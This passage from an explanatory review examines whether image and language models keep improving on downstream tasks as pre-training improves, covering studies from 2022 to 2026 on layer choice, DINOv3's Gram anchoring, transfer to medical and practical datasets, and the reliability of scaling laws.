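| Tracking objects in video (higher is better) | 32 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
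| Segmentation, or labelling each pixel (higher is better) | 44 | 41.5 | 38.6 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 39 | 0.249 | 0.309 |

They also compared networks of four sizes on object detection. As the networks grew, results from the last layer stopped improving but results from the best layer continued to improve, so looking only at the last layer would wrongly suggest that scaling had stopped helping. The largest network had a different training schedule, so its place on the curve is an estimate.

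Larger batches and a new optimiser with a higher learning rate both help the network fit its training objective, but they did not improve detection even at the best layer. So a closer fit to the upstream task does not always produce better general features.

Bolya and colleagues then trained the last layer to imitate the network's own layer 41. Afterwards the last layer did well on detection, depth and segmentation, so the network already contained the information those tasks needed. For tracking, they also had to train the last layer to imitate a separate segmentation model.

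This is good evidence that the upper layers can hide useful features, and that some apparent saturation comes from where researchers take the features. It doesn't show that the same happened with JFT, because the training objective was different and the tasks depend on where things are in an image, whereas Abnar and colleagues mostly tested what the image contains. The best layer can also vary by task within one network. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) found that in DINOv2, a Meta network that learns without labels, the best layer was 18 for estimating surface direction, 21 for depth and 24 for segmentation.

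### Spatial detail that fades during training

*DINOv3* (2025), the successor to DINOv2, shows the conflict over training time instead of depth. Its network has 6.7 billion parameters and was also trained without labels. ImageNet accuracy, measured with a linear classifier on frozen features, rose throughout training. Segmentation improved at first, but after about 200,000 training steps it got worse and eventually fell below its early level, which is more severe than saturation.

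The network produces one summary of the whole image and a separate set of features for each small patch. As training went on, the patch features became more like the summary, and the features of unrelated patches became more alike. Classification can tolerate this when the task is only to detect that a picture contains a dog, but segmentation requires finding the dog's edges.

Meta's researchers repaired the damage with a method they call Gram anchoring. They calculate the similarity between every pair of patches in an image, and penalise the network when these similarities drift from those of an earlier checkpoint. The features can still change. The segmentation score rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%. About two points of the segmentation gain came from feeding the earlier checkpoint sharper images.

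*DINOv3* is the weakest of these tests of the 2021 explanation, because the conflict is between two downstream tasks, one of them ImageNet, and the damage is to patch features rather than to what a classification head stores. It does show that a network can lose some of what it learned as it learns other things during a long run, and that a change in the training objective, Gram anchoring, can largely prevent this. Gram anchoring may not work equally well everywhere, since *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that its effects depend on the size of the network and on which earlier features serve as the reference.

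## Later tests in image and language models, 2022 to 2026

Nearly all the tests in the 2021 study gave the network only a few labelled examples, and all the networks were image classifiers. Later researchers have used many more downstream labels, much larger networks and datasets, and language models.

### Fine-tuning on practical image datasets

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noted that the 2021 study judged networks mainly by linear classifiers on frozen features. They instead fine-tuned 19 ImageNet networks whose upstream accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%. Their six datasets came from practical applications rather than web searches: camera-trap photographs of animals, retinal photographs of diabetic eye disease, microscope images of proteins, skin lesions, diseased cassava leaves and satellite images. Each had between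 about 2,900 and 46,000 training images, so labels were much more plentiful than in the 2021 study.

Among networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy, the fitted line was almost flat on four of the six tasks. Its slope was below 0.05, so ten more points on ImageNet went with less than half a point more downstream. The slope was 0.11 for camera traps and 0.29 for proteins. The correlations were weak (0.44 at most), so these slopes are rough estimates. Proteins gained the most, which is odd because they look much less like ImageNet photographs than cassava leaves do.

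A flat line can also mean that a task has no room left for improvement. Fang and colleagues checked this against the leaderboards of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. On eye disease, the best entry scored 0.936 for agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect. With extra data, sharper images and more varied distortions of the training images, Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and their deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890. The task therefore had room for improvement, but the network that was better on ImageNet did not score higher. On cassava leaves, the winning team's MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, scored 89.4%, and the team's Vision Transformer scored 88.8%. A combination of networks reached 91.3%.

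The other two flat tasks are weaker evidence. On satellite images, every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%, so that task was probably near its ceiling. On skin lesions, the trend was stronger when the researchers measured accuracy instead of how well the network ranked malignant lesions above benign ones.

Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the images matters. All 12 datasets in the 2018 study by Kornblith and colleagues came from the web, as ImageNet did. The upstream data matters too. OpenAI trained its CLIP networks on a more diverse set of captioned images, and they did better than ImageNet networks with the same architecture on three of the six tasks. One of the three was Cassava, so a task whose results are flat across ImageNet networks can still benefit from different pre-training data.

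### A network with 22 billion parameters

In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues tested scale much more directly by training ViT-22B on about four billion images from an enlarged JFT. Drawing on methods from the 2021 study, which Dehghani co-wrote, they set the weight decay in the head 100 times higher than in the body to improve few-shot results, and they repeated the 2021 few-shot tests on 25 tasks.

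Larger networks did better on many of these tasks, but not all. The researchers plot each task but do not discuss which ones stayed flat. They suggest that ViT-22B's longer list of features (6,144 numbers per image, against 1,792 for the next largest network) makes it easier for a classifier with few examples to overfit. If so, some of the flat lines would result from the way the networks were tested. Absolute accuracy also varied widely, from close to 100% on flowers to below 20% on two tasks about an object's orientation, for every network and number of shots.

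Other tests in the paper give exact numbers:

| Test (higher is better) | 1.8 billion parameters | 3.9 billion | 22 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, frozen features | 89.0% | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| ObjectNet, everyday objects in unusual positions | 69.6% | 71.5% | 74.3% |
| iNaturalist, 5,089 fine-grained categories | 66.7% | 67.8% | 70.0% |
| Segmentation, 1/16 of the labels | 42.4 | not given | 44.7 |
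| Segmentation, all labels | 55.6 | not given | 54.9 |

ObjectNet accuracy was still rising by two or three points per step when ImageNet accuracy had almost stopped rising. Someone who followed only ImageNet would have concluded too early that scale had stopped helping. In segmentation, the largest network was ahead when labels were scarce and slightly behind when they were plentiful.

How researchers read out the features mattered more than any of these increases in scale. On VTAB's structured tasks, such as counting objects, a linear classifier on ViT-22B's final features averaged 35.7%. Using features from all layers raised the average to 48.2%, and fine-tuning raised it to 61.8%. As in the layer experiments above, the network contained much more useful information than a linear classifier could extract from its final features.

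### A hundred billion image-text pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of upstream data by training networks to match images with text on 1, 10 or 100 billion different pairs from the web. They kept computing power equal by having every network process 100 billion pairs in total, so the one with the smallest dataset went through each pair about 100 times.

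| 10-shot error (lower is better) | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal histology | 25.2% | 26.2% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet | 32.4% | 29.8% | 29.3% |
| Caltech101 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| Birds | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Dollar Street, guessing where a photograph comes from | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items from homes around the world. When the training data increased from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, the researchers found no significant improvement across the standard benchmarks (p = 0.9) but a clear one across tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002). For many places, a random sample of the web contains few pictures, so a network may need a larger sample to learn them.

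Colorectal histology was one of the two tasks that flattened most clearly in 2021, and it was flat again here with a different training objective and different data, even though the network still got a quarter of the answers wrong. The experiment varied the number of distinct pairs, not upstream accuracy, so it does not show where the networks would fall on the 2021 curve. More training on the same data improved every task whose trend the researchers plotted, but they did not plot the trend for histology.

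Wang and colleagues also used a CLIP network to select five billion English image-text pairs whose text matched the image well. Networks trained on these did better on standard Western benchmarks than networks trained on unfiltered English pairs, but worse on tests of cultural diversity. The two datasets were the same size and neither gave better results on every test, which is fairly direct evidence against a single best model.

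### From one loss to another in language models

Abnar and colleagues had left language for future work. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, took up a similar question with 528 models, 88 on each of six text and code datasets. They measured loss on the upstream data and on other material, without any further training, and fitted

L_down = K(L_up − E_up)^κ + E_down

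Here E_up is the lowest upstream loss the fit allows, and E_down is the downstream loss that remains when upstream loss reaches E_up. This is the 2021 law with losses in place of errors, except that the 2021 law sets the lowest possible upstream error to zero. The curves also predicted fairly well the losses of larger models trained with 20 times as much computing power.

The exponent κ determines whether returns diminish. If κ is 2, removing the first half of the reducible upstream loss (the part above E_up) removes 75% of the reducible downstream loss, and removing the second half removes the remaining 25%. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found diminishing returns of this kind when models trained on English web text predicted computer code. These models also had a higher loss floor on code than models trained on code.

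On multiple-choice questions, returns often increased. For ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, κ was 0.36 with one of the upstream datasets. At that value, the same two steps would remove 22% and then 78% of the reducible downstream loss. The researchers suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the upstream text, which models learn late. The far end of these curves is uncertain because it depends on estimating E_up and E_down, which the researchers call fundamentally difficult.

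The main 2021 fits also could not have shown increasing returns, because the top edge of a convex hull never gets steeper from left to right.

### Why accuracy and loss can disagree

On multiple-choice questions, these researchers measured loss on the correct answer, whereas the 2021 study measured accuracy. Loss can fall steadily while accuracy stays flat or jumps. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 5% and the most likely wrong answer 20%. Later the correct answer rises to 15%, and then to 25%, while the wrong one stays at 20%. The loss falls from 3.00 to 1.90 to 1.39, but the model gets the question right only at the last step. If the correct answer then rises to 90%, the loss falls further and accuracy does not change.

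Accuracy can therefore hide progress both before a model gets a question right and afterwards. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's loss on the harder ARC-Challenge questions followed a smooth curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Loss and accuracy can even move in opposite directions. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 25% to 30% while that of a wrong answer rises from 20% to 35%, the loss improves but the model's answer becomes wrong.

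Some plateaus in image accuracy may also hide progress in this way. But a pathologist who needs the right label gains little from a network that has only become more confident about slides it already classified correctly.

One problem with average upstream loss is that models with the same average can differ in which words they predict well. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its early results and its losses on individual pieces of text. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve based on average loss, even though the researchers gave the curve the model's true future loss. On eight of ten main benchmarks, a version of the forecaster given only average probabilities did worse than one given no information about loss.

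### What moves the curve

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models during training) to study what determines the relation between upstream and downstream loss. Model size, the length of text a model processes at once, and the optimiser settings hardly mattered. Changing the architecture had a small effect, while changing the upstream data moved the whole curve. The table shows some of their downstream losses for models with about 420 million parameters, trained on roughly the same amount of text. Llama is a Transformer, and Mamba uses a running summary of the text instead of attention.

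| Upstream data | Model | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | Llama | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| C4, general web pages | Llama | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 5.04 | 2.94 |

Models trained on educational pages did much better on exam questions, while those trained on general pages did slightly better on everyday descriptions. These results support Abnar and colleagues' argument that people who scale up pre-training should also make the data more diverse. Model size had only a small effect, as in the controlled 2021 runs.

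Upstream loss may stop predicting downstream performance as it nears its minimum. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until they almost reached it. Larger models did better downstream than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. Downstream accuracy also kept rising with further training after upstream loss had stopped falling, which is the reverse of saturation.

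The researchers argue that ordinary training favours "flat" solutions, in which small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that these solutions have more useful features. The text they used was much simpler than real language, and they say that reaching the minimum on real large-scale data still takes too much compute. This is probably why Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not see the effect. Still, the effect means that a downstream score at perfect upstream performance, such as the 2021 saturation value, may have more than one value even for one task and one upstream dataset.

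### How often single tasks improve predictably

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 language tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested in 2024. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as upstream loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

Not all of the other 61% are cases of saturation. Some are sudden jumps, which are improvements but hard to predict. Some of the irregularity also depends on the experiment. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a collection of models with a narrow range of losses, but did in another with a wider range. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one collection and improved smoothly in the other, though the two experiments used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

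Even the choice of text for measuring upstream loss can change how training datasets compare. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one dataset looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning for many failures to find scaling laws in small models. They found no reliable law for upstream loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Poor tuning is less likely to explain the irregular downstream tasks, because those plots already use the upstream loss each model reached, regardless of how well it was tuned. For downstream abilities, Lourie and colleagues assume that models with the same training data and the same loss are equally capable,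 which they take from Mayilvahanan and colleagues and do not retest.

### Do general-purpose models settle the question?

Claim (b), that every downstream task improves as upstream performance improves, now has exceptions in both images and language. Colorectal histology and diabetic eye disease are among the clearer ones. The exceptions follow different patterns, and some language tasks improve faster as upstream loss falls. There is also more direct evidence against claim (c), that one pre-trained model can be best for everything, because changing only the selection of data can help one group of tasks and hurt another. These comparisons used fairly small models, and a mixture of the datasets might do well on both groups.

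In 2026, the same general-purpose model can write software, prove theorems, translate and answer questions about photographs. This would be very surprising if performance on most tasks soon plateaued at a low level as pre-training improved. It is good evidence against reading the 2021 study to mean that one model cannot be good at many things.

But developers did more than scale up one fixed upstream task to build these models. They also added code, mathematics, more languages and images to the data, changed the training objectives, and trained the models further on instructions and with rewards for good answers. If a company adds millions of tissue slides to its training data, its model will probably get better at classifying tissue, but that improvement does not come "almost for free" from progress on something else.

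Scale and variety are hard to separate completely. Wang and colleagues used 100 billion pairs, a larger sample of the same web, and the extra size alone brought in enough unusual material to improve results on Dollar Street.

Progress in general-purpose models is also uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This is probably partly because developers can reward a model automatically when a computer can check its answers. The gap would then come from training after pre-training, and models could still be improving at open-ended tasks, but more slowly.

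A better test would scale up one family of models while keeping the data mixture, objective and later training the same, and would measure performance on many different tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues came fairly close to this, but their largest models had 3.3 billion parameters and no later training.
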